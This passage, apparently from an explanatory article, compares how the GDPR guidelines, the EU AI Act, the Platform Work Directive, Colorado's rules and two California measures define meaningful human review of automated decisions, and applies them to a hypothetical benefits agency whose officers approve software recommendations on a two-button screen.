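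California has separate privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan describes their three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets the test, the system counts as replacing human decision-making and the regulations apply. They cover only businesses that exceed a certain size or handle enough personal data, and don't cover public benefits.

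### Which rules would catch the two-button screen?

The table compares what each rule requires of the person who reviews an automated output. The entries for Colorado and California follow the accounts by Staney, SmarterArticles and Zweifel-Keegan.

| Rule | Facts of the case | Knowledge of the system | Time | Authority to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | All the relevant data | General competence | Not mentioned | Yes |
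| AI Act | Not expressly | Yes, including its limitations | Only "necessary support" | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive | Not expressly | Competence and training | Enough staff | Yes, with protection from punishment |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Substantial information besides the output | Expertise in the subject only | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 947 | Supporting information | None reported | None reported | The employer can't use an output the reviewer fails to corroborate |
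| California's privacy regulations | Any other relevant information | How to interpret and use the output | None reported | Yes |

Nearly every rule gives the reviewer authority to disagree, which is easy for an organisation to grant on paper. Giving reviewers enough time is the most expensive condition to meet, and only Colorado's rules explicitly include it in the test. An agency in Europe could argue that it met the GDPR guidelines by putting the full file one click away from an officer with 90 seconds per claim. The argument should fail, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in 90 seconds if the file takes ten minutes to read, but a regulator would first have to find out how much time the officer had.

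The original two-button screen would fail most clearly under the GDPR. An officer who sees only a name and a recommendation has considered none of the relevant data, so her approval would not count as meaningful human involvement. The screen would probably fail under the AI Act too, once its rules apply, because she knows nothing about how the system fails. It might pass under the AI Act if officers had excellent training but still couldn't see the file.

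Colorado's rules would presume that the recommendation influenced her, and the agency would have no evidence to the contrary. The applicant would then be entitled to an explanation and could ask for a review by someone working without AI. However, the rules may not cover public agencies. The Colorado General Assembly's text protects people whose eligibility is evaluated by "a person doing business in Colorado", and an agency's lawyers might argue that this doesn't include the agency.

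The other three rules wouldn't apply, since the applicant is neither a platform worker nor an employee, and California's privacy regulations don't cover public benefits. But SB 947 might one day protect a benefits officer in California. If her employer used software to measure how quickly she processed claims, someone would have to check the score against other evidence before disciplining her for taking ten minutes to read a file.

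The applicant would still have to discover that something was wrong. Her letter says that an officer refused her claim, but she can't tell from it whether the officer considered the claim carefully or spent two seconds on it. Under the European guidelines, organisations should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, which gives a regulator something to inspect. In Colorado, the agency would have to produce evidence of what the officer had read and the time available to read it, or accept that the software had influenced the decision.
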